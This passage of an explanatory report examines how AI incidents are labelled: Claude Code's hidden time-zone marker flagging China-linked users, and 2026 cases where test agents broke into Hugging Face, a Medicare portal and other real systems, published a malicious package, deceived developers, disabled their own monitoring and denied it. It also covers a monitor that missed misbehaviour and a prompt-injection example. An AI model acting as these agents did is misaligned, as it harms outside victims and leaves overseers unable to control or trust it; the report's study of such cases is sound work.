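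Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, compared several versions of Claude Code and found the function in 2.1.91, 2.1.92 and 2.1.196, but not in 2.1.90. Schmalbach counted 147 entries in the domain list. The first was "cn", so any address ending in .cn matched, whether or not it belonged to an AI laboratory.

### What three bits could reveal

Four apostrophes and two date formats give eight combinations, so each request carried at most three bits. That is enough to record whether the time zone is Chinese, whether the address is on the list, and whether it contains a keyword.

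In its notice, the ministry made the broader claim that Claude Code could send "sensitive information", including users' location and identity identifiers, to remote servers without their consent.

The claim about location is only roughly true. The marker could show that a computer's clock was set to a mainland Chinese time zone, but it could not distinguish Shanghai from Urumqi, about 3,000 kilometres away. It would miss a user in Beijing who had set the clock to London time, and would flag an engineer in Berlin who had set it to Shanghai time. Still, this one bit could be useful to Anthropic, because a transfer station hides the user's network address, which would normally give a rough location, but doesn't change the computer's clock.

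The marker did not contain a name, an account number or the server address. Anthropic could tell that an address was on the list, but not whether it belonged to Alibaba or Baidu. Sending the marker a thousand times would reveal nothing further unless the user changed a setting. By contrast, an attacker exploiting the flaw recorded as CVE-2026-54316 could have used repeated downloads to obtain a whole password piece by piece.

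Another part of Thereallo's code gives some support to the ministry's claim about identity. The function that inserted the date also inserted the user's email address if Claude Code had one. A single request could therefore contain both the hidden marker and an email address in plain text, and whoever received it could link the two. The ministry did not mention email addresses, so it is unclear whether it had this in mind. It may have meant the clues about a user's employer, or it may have overstated what the marker contained.

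It is also unclear who received the marker. Requests went first to the server the user had chosen, and its operator may not have forwarded the text unchanged. Schmalbach did not capture live traffic, so his analysis shows only what Claude Code prepared to send. The marker's stated purpose implies that Anthropic expected to receive some of these requests.

### From a Reddit post to a state warning

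The dispute went from a Reddit post to a government warning in eight days.

On 30 June, a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 described the function, and Thereallo and Schmalbach published their own analyses. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) reports that the Reddit user called the function "a fundamental violation of user trust". Thereallo wrote more mildly that it was "not a malicious feature" but a strange choice for a tool that requires trust. Schmalbach preferred the term "covert route fingerprinting" and thought the Reddit post described the mechanism correctly but gave it too broad a label.

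Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied on X the same day. He called the function "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He wrote that the team had since introduced stronger protections and would remove the code in the next day's release. Version 2.1.91, the first with the marker, came out on 2 April, so Shihipar may have been counting from the start of internal work.

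By 1 July, the OECD's monitor, AIM, had an entry for the case, titled *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users*. Its summary was accurate, but its explanation for the "AI incident" label described a different story, in which a boss's use of AI projections had harmed employees' mental health and created a toxic workplace. AIM's software may have drawn on an unrelated article. The entry's other tags, such as privacy and transparency, fit the Claude Code case, but a reader could not tell whether the "incident" label was based on that case or on the workplace story. It is unclear whether the OECD has since corrected the entry.

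On 2 July, Alibaba told its staff in an internal notice that Claude Code carried "back-door risks" and that they could not use it in the office from 10 July. The ministry used the word "back-door" six days later. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) reports that the company had added Claude Code to a list of high-risk software "with security vulnerabilities". The notice mentioned a "comprehensive evaluation" but did not give its results.

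Alibaba had commercial reasons to want its staff off Claude Code, and it recommended its own coding tool, Qoder, instead. AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also accused Alibaba in June of the largest known distillation attack on Claude. Alibaba may still have been worried about its data. The hidden list included its corporate domain and that of its affiliate Ant Group, which had given staff Claude accounts through a Singapore company, according to the Chinese technology site CNMO (2026).

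On 8 July, the ministry published its warning, which the financial outlet Yicai reprinted in full as *工信部发布防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* (2026). The warning covered Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 and advised organisations to check their computers immediately, then uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the "backdoor code". It also advised them to restrict development tools' access to outside networks and monitor traffic.

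The ministry said that the NVDB had found the problem through "monitoring". It released no code or captured traffic and credited no researchers. The range of versions it listed matches the one that outside developers had already published, so it may have relied on their work or repeated it.

The warning was a "risk notice", not a numbered vulnerability record. Its title uses the phrase 安全后门隐患, roughly "hidden danger of a security backdoor". The Standard (2026), which carried the Reuters report, translated this as a "backdoor" risk, while McCann wrote of "security backdoor vulnerabilities". The Chinese phrase is more cautious than McCann's version, but the ministry's advice refers to "backdoor code" as if it were known to exist.

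On 9 July, Anthropic responded that people in China were never supposed to use Claude Code, according to Chow (2026) in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks*. That response addresses who may use the product but not what the code did. McCann also reports that Anthropic insisted the function was not a backdoor.

Both Shen and Chow write for the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns.

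| Who | Label | Basis for it |
|---|---|---|
| Thereallo | Steganography, "not a malicious feature" | Code from a copy of version 2.1.196 that Anthropic had signed |
| Schmalbach | Covert route fingerprinting | Comparison of four versions and a local reproduction |
| Anthropic | Experiment against resellers and distillation | Its own account of the purpose |
| AIM | AI incident | An explanation about another story |
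| Alibaba | Back-door risks | An unpublished evaluation |
| NVDB | Danger of a security backdoor | Unspecified monitoring |

The developers provided the most evidence and used the most cautious labels. They could examine what the code did, but not why Anthropic wrote it or how the company used the results.

### Was it a backdoor?

In ordinary security usage, a backdoor must give someone access as well as being hidden. The case for the ministry's label rests on concealment. A company that inspects its outgoing traffic needs to understand what it sees, and Anthropic designed the marker so that an inspector would overlook it. Claude Code can also read files and run commands, so a hidden function in it deserves more suspicion than one in a program that can't. LegitMichel777 argued that this kind of access could allow remote control or data theft.

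But the marker only sent information out. Nobody has shown that Anthropic or anyone else could use it to open a file or run a command. Penligent, a security company, concluded that the evidence pointed to a failure of transparency and did not show that the mechanism gave anyone a "secret shell" on developers' machines. The CWE entry for trapdoors requires access to resources without the normal checks. The risk LegitMichel777 described comes from the permissions users give Claude Code and would exist without the marker.

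The machine-learning meaning of "backdoor" does not fit either, because the marker was ordinary program code, not something planted in a model. On the public evidence, "backdoor" is therefore the wrong technical term, though someone could reasonably use it in everyday speech to mean a secret function.

### Telemetry, hidden function or privacy breach?

The marker's contents fit the definition of telemetry, and three bits are much less than many programs collect. Schmalbach objects that normal telemetry has a name, a documented format and a policy that covers it. The security company Malwarebytes says users might expect some telemetry but not a hidden channel. The code Thereallo published added the marker without checking any privacy setting, so opting out of ordinary telemetry would apparently have made no difference. "Telemetry" alone leaves out the secrecy that people objected to, so "undisclosed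 telemetry" would be a more accurate term.

Anthropic's best defence of the secrecy is that an open signal would not have worked. Thereallo suggested a documented telemetry field, but a reseller could delete that field before forwarding the request. A reseller who didn't know about the apostrophe would probably leave it in place. However, the marker was easy to defeat once somebody found it, which weakens this defence. Thereallo points out that a user could change the time zone or the server's name. A capable laboratory could do so in minutes, but an ordinary developer would probably never know to do it.

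The CWE type that fits best is "hidden functionality", which covers undocumented functions that users cannot easily notice. The Decoder reports that the release notes for version 2.1.91 did not mention the check, and Anthropic had scrambled the lists. The definition does not depend on motive, so the label would apply even if Anthropic is entirely right about the check's purpose. Anthropic could argue that customers expect a company to enforce its terms, and that publishing every anti-fraud check would help fraudsters. Banks keep some of their checks secret for the same reason, although those usually run on the bank's own computers rather than the customer's, where this one ran.

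Whether the marker breached anyone's privacy depends on what users had agreed to and what Anthropic did with the results. A time zone reveals little by itself, but combined with an email address it could indicate that a particular person was in China and using a service that Anthropic prohibits there. That person could then lose their account or get into trouble with an employer. Consent is doubtful because nobody told users about the check.

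However, Claude Code users already send Anthropic their prompts and often their source code, and three more bits add little to that. Anthropic can also argue that people who broke its regional rules had no right to expect it not to look for them, but this argument would not cover everyone affected. A multinational company could use a gateway for ordinary security reasons, and Claude Code would mark requests from an employee whose laptop was set to Shanghai time. The privacy objection is reasonable, but the public evidence does not show whether Anthropic kept the markers or linked them to named people.

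MIIT could have categorised the alleged problem as "unauthorised transmission" (违规传输). Its trial guidance on reporting data-security risks uses that category for data sent without permission and contrary to the relevant rules, and the NVDB notice itself ends by warning organisations about sensitive data leaving in violation of rules. The category would have described the alleged problem without implying that anyone could break in, though the ministry would still have needed to identify the rule that the transmission broke.

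The choice of label affects what a security team does next. A team that reads "backdoor" may search its computers for signs of an intruder and replace every password that Claude Code could have reached. One that reads "unauthorised transmission" would look at what the tool sent and to whom. For this marker, upgrading and reviewing outgoing requests would deal with the known problem, and the ministry recommended both, among other steps. Alibaba went further and banned the tool, not just the affected versions.

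### Would the marker get a CVE or AIID entry?

The marker appears to have no CVE record or AI Incident Database (AIID) entry. Neither the ministry's notice nor the published analyses cite one.

Anthropic designed the function on purpose, but the CVE Program's rules do not exempt intended features. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) could therefore find that the marker violated an implicit policy that a programming tool should not secretly report on its user. It seems more likely that a CNA would find no security impact, because the marker gave an attacker no useful access. Anthropic was not yet a CNA in early July, so another organisation would have had to decide on any request for an identifier made then. Anthropic would now normally decide first.

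A security team that tracks only CVE records could have missed the marker. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists CVE-2026-54316 as affecting Claude Code from version 0.2.54 until 2.1.163. A team that upgraded to 2.1.163 in June would have fixed that flaw but still had a version with the marker.

The AIID accepts public allegations of harm, so editors could start with the claim that Anthropic violated users' privacy. They would then have to decide whether an AI system played a causal role. The checks ran in ordinary code, and the model only received the altered sentence. The same privacy objection would apply to this code in a word processor. Under the AIID's current guide, editors could reasonably place the case outside the database's scope, or record it as an "issue" if they thought an AI system might cause harm later.

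AIM's "incident" label is also questionable. The OECD's definition includes violations of human rights and certain legal rights, so the label could be right if Anthropic unlawfully collected personal data. If the only concern is that the data might be misused in future, "hazard" would be more accurate. AIM's explanation might have shown which of these the software based the label on if it had been about the right story.

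### How officials described OpenClaw

Chinese officials used different language about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can operate a computer for its user. The NVDB first published a list of "six dos and six don'ts" for the tool. In March 2026, a state research centre on industrial information security issued a longer warning, which refers readers to that list.

The centre says that OpenClaw has "unclear trust boundaries" and that attackers could take it over by giving it misleading instructions or poisoning its supply chain. It describes more than 80 known vulnerabilities, malicious plug-ins that could steal industrial drawings, and control panels that companies might leave open to the internet. Possible results include stopped production lines and damaged equipment. These harms are much more serious than any attributed to the Claude Code marker, yet the centre did not use the word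 "backdoor".

The use of the word "backdoor" may depend on intent. The centre treated OpenClaw's problems as defects, bad settings and attacks by outsiders, whereas Anthropic had deliberately put a hidden function in Claude Code. That distinction is reasonable, but the choice of word may instead be political, since Anthropic is an American company that had accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models. Two notices from different bodies are too few to show which explanation is right.

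The practical advice also differed. The centre told companies how to keep using OpenClaw more safely, by denying it system-level permissions, isolating it from industrial control networks and installing updates. The ministry recommended uninstalling or upgrading the affected versions of Claude Code, which was feasible because Anthropic could remove the whole function. No single update could remove OpenClaw's broader risks. For example, the centre warned that even without an attacker, the agent might ignore an operator's legitimate commands, or misunderstand a request and publish confidential production data.

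## How misbehaviour by AI agents is recorded

In 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) from Anthropic and OpenAI got into the computer systems of real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. Since no outside attacker had directed the agents, vulnerability databases had little to record about them. Incident databases recorded many of the cases but often gave different causes for the same case, and the developers held most of the evidence that could establish the cause.

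### Why misbehaviour fits vulnerability records badly

A shop's AI assistant might refund £400 to an upset customer when its limit is £50. Because no attacker is involved, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) would struggle to identify an exploitable weakness, though that might change if other customers learned that sounding upset brings larger refunds.

There may be no faulty line of code either, because the behaviour depends on the model, its instructions and what has happened so far in the session. The same version of a model can therefore behave well or badly, as Anthropic showed by rerunning parts of a test in which its Claude Mythos 5 model had attacked outsiders. A reminder of which systems the model was allowed to access stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the model took three more steps first.

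A new version may also make misbehaviour rarer without ending it. In simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. The exercises were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. Listing Mythos 5.1 as "fixed" in a record would be wrong, but listing it as "affected" would hide a large improvement.

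Incident databases do not need a defect, but their editors still have to say what part the AI system played.

### Anthropic's July and September explanations

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had got into three organisations' systems.

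In each case, Claude was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

Anthropic judged the cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software and settings around a model, and an alignment failure occurs when the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic argued that the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for part of the exercise.

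Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of that argument. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it added a fourth case and described two failures. The first, the "proximate cause", was the configuration error in Irregular's test environment. That error exposed the second, misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's pre-release checks had not found.

Anthropic divided the misaligned behaviour into biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. In its most worrying example, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used access gained from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

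Throughout the run, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic had taken this largely at face value in July, and tested it for the September assessment:

1. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps.
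2. They reran the moment at which the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model said that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before.
3. They told it outright that it had reached a live system on the public internet. It gave up its original route in every rerun, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

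The second experiment is the best evidence against the July explanation. If a mistaken belief had caused the behaviour, weakening the belief should have changed the behaviour. The third experiment shows that the belief still had some effect. Anthropic relied heavily on language models to grade the results, and the reruns began partway through a session, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

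Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional target. Whoever wrote the instructions had not specified which systems were off limits, and so shares responsibility for this case. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, but it carried on in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck.

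Anthropic found no sign in any of the cases that a model had a goal beyond its assigned task or had tried to hide what it did.

### Dividing the cause between model, set-up and operator

The AIID's test of causation, whether the harm would probably have happened anyway, also works for each part of these cases.

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, which makes the set-up a cause. The company also placed other models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. The newer Claude Opus 5 held back every time, while Mythos 5 did so about 23% of the time, so the model was a cause as well. Correcting either the set-up or the model would probably have prevented the harm, so "misconfiguration" and "misalignment" can both be accurate labels.

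Isolating the tests is the more reliable of the two remedies. When Anthropic replaced the research model with Opus 5 in the same session, Opus 5 almost never held back.

Decisions by Anthropic's staff were another cause. They trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Employees found the version without these exercises more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now thinks that omitting the exercises was a mistake and probably made the model less aligned. A record that lists only "the model" as the cause would leave out this decision.

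The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in its tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges, so misconfiguration cannot explain the agents' behaviour there. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* reports 19 "unsanctioned actions" from 26 July onwards, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Many allegedly involved deceiving real software developers to get them to accept malicious code. This supports Anthropic's later explanation over its earlier one, since the same model misbehaved in another organisation's tests without the same error.

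All these tests measured hacking ability, and the Claude models ran without their usual safeguards against misuse, so the cases are weaker evidence about how agents behave during ordinary work.

### OpenAI's cases

"Misconfiguration" fits the Hugging Face breach less well, because OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave an isolated environment. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, described the event mildly as "testing conducted by OpenAI" in which models "accessed" Hugging Face. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies later put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and tasks so difficult that the models "cheated".

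In another case, OpenAI agents took over a German programming wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters reported it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said the "misalignment" event was "similar to the ones we'd shared". The "misalignment" label helped to justify not publishing the incident. But events with similar causes can have different victims, and the wiki's users could not have learned about their case from a report on Hugging Face.

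OpenAI then set up a framework for disclosing such events. It published six reports in September, which news outlets described differently. Axios called them "safety incidents" in its headline and "misalignment incidents" in the page's title (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* used a vaguer phrase, which has the advantage of not assuming a cause. Four more reports followed in October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

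Later that month, OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reports that the company suggested "benign" over-persistence as a possible cause but had no satisfying explanation. An over-persistent agent tries too hard to finish its task and ignores limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) had warned that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. But persistence alone does not easily explain why one of the two agents also falsely denied what it had done.

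### The Medicare breach

The breach of an Australian Medicare data portal began with an ordinary request. Somebody had asked an internal OpenAI agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released in November:

- **19 June:** The agent fails to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then breaks into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieves both public and non-public data.
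- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team has found the event in a review of past runs and documented it internally.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** Services Australia's security staff see the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox.
- **14 September:** The agency's security chief tells colleagues about an investigation into "a potential vulnerability".
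- **15 September:** The agency confirms that the flaw exists.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach about two weeks after the email. He said "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). In most headlines, the agent had "hacked" or "breached" Medicare.

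OpenAI's label was accurate, since the portal did have a vulnerability for Services Australia to repair. But it was incomplete because it left out the agent's intrusion, which was OpenAI's responsibility to explain and prevent. The agency's staff spent their first days checking the flaw, as any security team would have had to do. The label did not conceal the intrusion, because the email also stated that an OpenAI model had read internal files.

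It is unclear whether a subject line such as "our agent broke into your server" would have brought a faster response. The choice of inbox added a delay of about a day and a half, whereas OpenAI had waited at least four weeks after documenting the event before sending anything.

### What each label would require

The table sets out the main competing labels. Some come from the organisations involved, and others are alternatives that fit the published facts.

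| Case | Possible label | Evidence it needs | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | Misconfiguration | Settings showing that the exercises could reach the internet | Isolate the exercises and check every connection |
| Anthropic's tests | Misalignment | Full transcripts, and reruns with changed facts | Change the model's training and the tests before release |
| UK institute's tests | Misalignment | Transcripts showing that the model understood it was deceiving real people | Change the training |
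| UK institute's tests | Excessive access | The test plan and the agents' permissions | Restrict what agents can reach during tests |
| Hugging Face | Intrusion | Hugging Face's access logs | Close the routes used and warn anyone affected |
| Hugging Face | Misalignment | Transcripts showing that the models knew they had left the test | Change the training and watch tests as they run |
| German wiki | Misalignment | The agents' transcripts and instructions | Change the training |
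| German wiki | Intrusion | The wiki's edit history and its rules on access | Restore the site and block the agents |
| Medicare | Vulnerability | A test confirming the flaw | Repair the portal |
| Medicare | Intrusion | Server logs, and confirmation that nobody gave permission | Find out what the agent took, and tell those affected |
| Medicare | Over-persistence | A transcript showing that the agent met blocks and kept trying to finish its research | Train agents to stop when a system refuses them |
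| Weakened monitoring | Over-persistence | Transcripts showing that the agents wanted only to finish their tasks | Set clearer limits and monitor long runs |
| Weakened monitoring | Misalignment | Signs that an agent meant to avoid oversight, or knew its denial was false | Retrain it and put monitoring beyond its control |

"Intrusion" requires the least evidence because it describes what happened, not why. An outsider can establish an intrusion from the victim's records. "Over-persistence" and "misalignment" both depend on why the agent acted, and over-persistence may be a mild form of misalignment. Anthropic classes recklessness as misalignment, and its definition of recklessness is close to what OpenAI calls over-persistence.

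### How AIID and AIM recorded the same events

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has separate records for Anthropic's three July cases. One of them, *Incident 1628* (2026), covers Mythos 5 and the harmful package. It lists Anthropic as the developer and both Anthropic and Irregular as deployers, which shows that responsibility may be shared. The record has no label for the cause, so its description would not have needed correcting when Anthropic changed its explanation. The editors added an abridged version of the September assessment to it.

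The record also links to 12 news stories about the July announcement. All 12 headlines say that Claude or Anthropic's AI "hacked", "breached" or "broke into" organisations, and none mentions a misconfiguration. Someone who reads only the headlines would not learn that Anthropic disputed the cause.

The OECD's monitor, AIM, does state a cause, but two of its entries contradict each other about the same three cases. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (30 July 2026) attributes the harm to the AI system's "use". *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (1 September 2026) attributes it to a "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)". The first entry is tagged for human or fundamental rights and the second for economic or property harm, so a search by type of harm could find either one without the other.

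Two more entries date from 10 August. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) attributes cases involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a misconfigured environment. The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) covers models from those companies and Moonshot, and describes the models as having "autonomously escaped". The first description fits Anthropic's cases better, because the Claude models used a connection that was already open.

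The databases also differ on the UK institute's tests. AIID lists the institute as the deployer and notes that nobody identified any real-world harm. AIID accepts near harm as an incident, whereas AIM should treat it as a hazard. Yet the OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) calls the tests an incident "despite no successful harm". AIM's software based this classification partly on the pressure that the agents put on developers, which could arguably count as harm in itself. It also cited "harmful intent", which is much harder to establish.

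The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page on the Medicare breach describes an agent that "reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks". This wording gives some support to the label "over-persistence", although it doesn't use that term. AIM appears to have no entry for the breach.

The difficulty of telling misuse from misbehaviour also arises outside the laboratory. An agent built with OpenClaw and Claude reportedly exploited a flaw in a Melbourne gym's booking system and cancelled a stranger's reservation to move its owner up a waiting list. The AI Incident Database lists the owner as a deployer and Anthropic among the developers. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) says that the system was "used and misused", but also that it acted "autonomously". If the owner never asked for the cancellation, "misbehaviour" would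 be a more accurate word than "misuse".

### Who holds the logs

To choose between these labels, an investigator needs the environment's settings, the victim's server logs and the agent's transcript, which includes its instructions, written reasoning and actions. Different parties usually hold these records.

Victims who notice an intrusion can show that it happened. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected anything. Hugging Face did notice, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a talk in which an OpenAI engineer said that OpenAI's staff learned of that breakout only when Hugging Face disclosed it. Even victims who notice an intrusion cannot see the agent's instructions or reasoning, so they cannot tell whether the agent was misaligned or a person told it to attack.

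Sometimes the organisation that tests a model holds the logs. AAP reported that, after the UK institute's announcement, Anthropic said it was working with the institute to get more details about Anthropic's own model. The announcement gave the public an account from an organisation that had not built the model, but the institute had designed the tests and so had an interest in how people divided the blame.

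In most of the other cases, the developer has been the main source, so developers influence which events become public. OpenAI could leave the wiki case unreported until journalists found it. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees had known about it for weeks and said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

A developer acting in good faith can also miss cases. Anthropic overlooked a set of transcripts in its first search, and found the fourth case only while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

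When the developer is the only source, outsiders can't easily test its label. Only Anthropic and Irregular could have done the reruns that overturned the July explanation, because the transcripts were private. Anthropic's later label was less flattering to its models, which makes it somewhat more credible, but readers still depend on the company's choice of experiments. Anthropic has published one transcript from the Mythos 5 case. It has also given METR an initial eight weeks of wide access to other transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. In August, OpenAI published its findings on the Hugging Face attack alongside reports from two independent research firms (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

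Even with a transcript, investigators can reach the wrong conclusion, since the model wrote part of it. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 case. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the model's written reasoning, which led it to treat everything as simulated, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. An investigator who relies on an agent's own explanation could make the same mistake, as Anthropic did in July.

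METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* partly avoids the argument about causes. It grades each incident's overreach and deception in four tiers, according to how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Readers can use the grades without deciding whether the agent was misaligned or merely persistent. The grades still depend on what companies release, and METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not report.

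## Proposed schemas for recording AI flaws

Suppose an employee at an accounting firm asks an AI office assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, contains a hidden instruction to send the firm's salary file to an outside address. The assistant sends the file.

A CVE record could describe the flaw in the assistant, and an AI Incident Database (AIID) record could describe the leak. Neither record has to show that the assistant obeyed an untrusted message or that it could send files without anyone's approval, although both facts would help prevent another leak. Researchers, companies and international bodies have therefore proposed new schemas, or sets of fields for describing a case.

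*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts the fields in several of the resulting forms, including its own. The table combines these counts with details from the other schemas' developers.

| Schema | What one record stands for | Required fields | Who chooses the category | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | One report of a flaw | 6 of up to 19 | Users can apply any of several taxonomies | 277 reports added in a recent rebuild |
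| MITRE ATLAS | One attack technique; a separate form covers incidents | 15 of 53 on the incident form | MITRE | Security teams analyse attacks with it |
| FLARE-AI | One flaw or incident | 6 of up to 30 | The person reporting | Online demonstration |
| Agent Incident Registry | One event, campaign or distinct vulnerability | A source link, a quotation and a set of labels, which can be "unknown" | One curator, checked by a second person | 487 records |
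| OECD common reporting framework | One incident or hazard | 7 of 29 | The person reporting | Internal use in the Netherlands |

### Records of flaws

AVID has entries going back to 2022. Its original schema labelled each flaw by its effect (security, ethics or performance) for auditors, and by the stage of work it belonged to, from understanding the business problem to deployment, for developers. For example, the report on the biased sentiment-rating model has the labels "Ethics", "Bias/Discrimination", "Group Fairness" and "Deployment".

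This taxonomy doesn't fit AI agents well. The version that Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce has categories for stolen models and poisoned data but none for prompt injection. Someone reporting the salary leak might have to settle for "Information Leak", which AVID places under "Over-permissive API". The privacy category is under performance, where a person searching for leaked data might not think to look.

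AVID also attracted few entries. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its public website, with no vulnerability dated later than 2023. A vulnerability entry could have several reports attached.

Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* reports that the project has since rebuilt the database. New records cover only general-purpose AI: downloadable models, services such as ChatGPT, developer tools, and the applications and agents built with them. Some of the 277 new reports describe flaws that already have CVE identifiers, including some in the OpenClaw agent. Others come from automated tests that try to make models misbehave.

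AVID has stopped adding vulnerability entries because the field has no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. Every new submission remains a "report". This lets AVID publish evidence before the field agrees on a definition, but no shared entry links new reports of the same underlying flaw.

AVID now offers a library of taxonomies that includes its original one. A security team can label a report with an attack technique or severity score, while a policy team can apply regulatory categories to the same evidence. Because early contributors disliked filling in the long form, AVID also offers software that drafts a report from a single web address. Majumdar gives no error rate for this tool, so contributors should check its drafts. Golpayegani and colleagues consider AVID's machine-readable format a notable advantage over other taxonomies used for AI incidents.

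FLARE-AI deals with a different problem. A researcher who finds a prompt that defeats several companies' models may have to report the same flaw on each company's own form. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations. Most forms asked for the model's name but had no set field for its version or for how the user accessed it. Developers said they needed these details because a model may behave differently on its maker's website than inside another company's product.

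*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier proposal for flaw reports by Longpre and other researchers, argued for stronger disclosure by outsiders. FLARE-AI defines a flaw similarly broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This resembles the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability but isn't limited to security, so a biased answer can qualify.

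A report goes through four steps:

1. The reporter says whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
2. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. They also sort the report into one of four types: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard.
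3. The reporter fills in the required fields, which cover the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the impact and the date. Optional fields include steps to reproduce the flaw and plans for making it public.
4. The software turns the answers into a machine-readable file. The reporter can download it or send it to chosen developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy.

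Reporters can create a record without anyone's approval, but nobody checks the labels before it is published. The paper's example, in which researchers extracted part of a model's internal settings by querying it in a particular way, shows why this could be a problem. The record lists "testing" as the way they found the flaw, yet it labels the case a real-world incident in which harm occurred. It also lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected version, although the description gives results for two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. An engineer who searched for either by version would miss the report.

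Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including 14 academics and 9 people from AI developers. In some sessions, security researchers used early prototypes of the form to report real flaws they had found. They pointed out ambiguous terms and fields that needed an "unknown" option, and the team revised the form. People who file reports generally wanted fewer questions, while those who receive them wanted more detail.

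These sessions helped improve the form but didn't test it against the 12 existing systems. The paper leaves for future work whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Several organisations have committed to receiving its reports. Without recipients, the form would add to the duplication it is meant to reduce.

### Records of attack techniques

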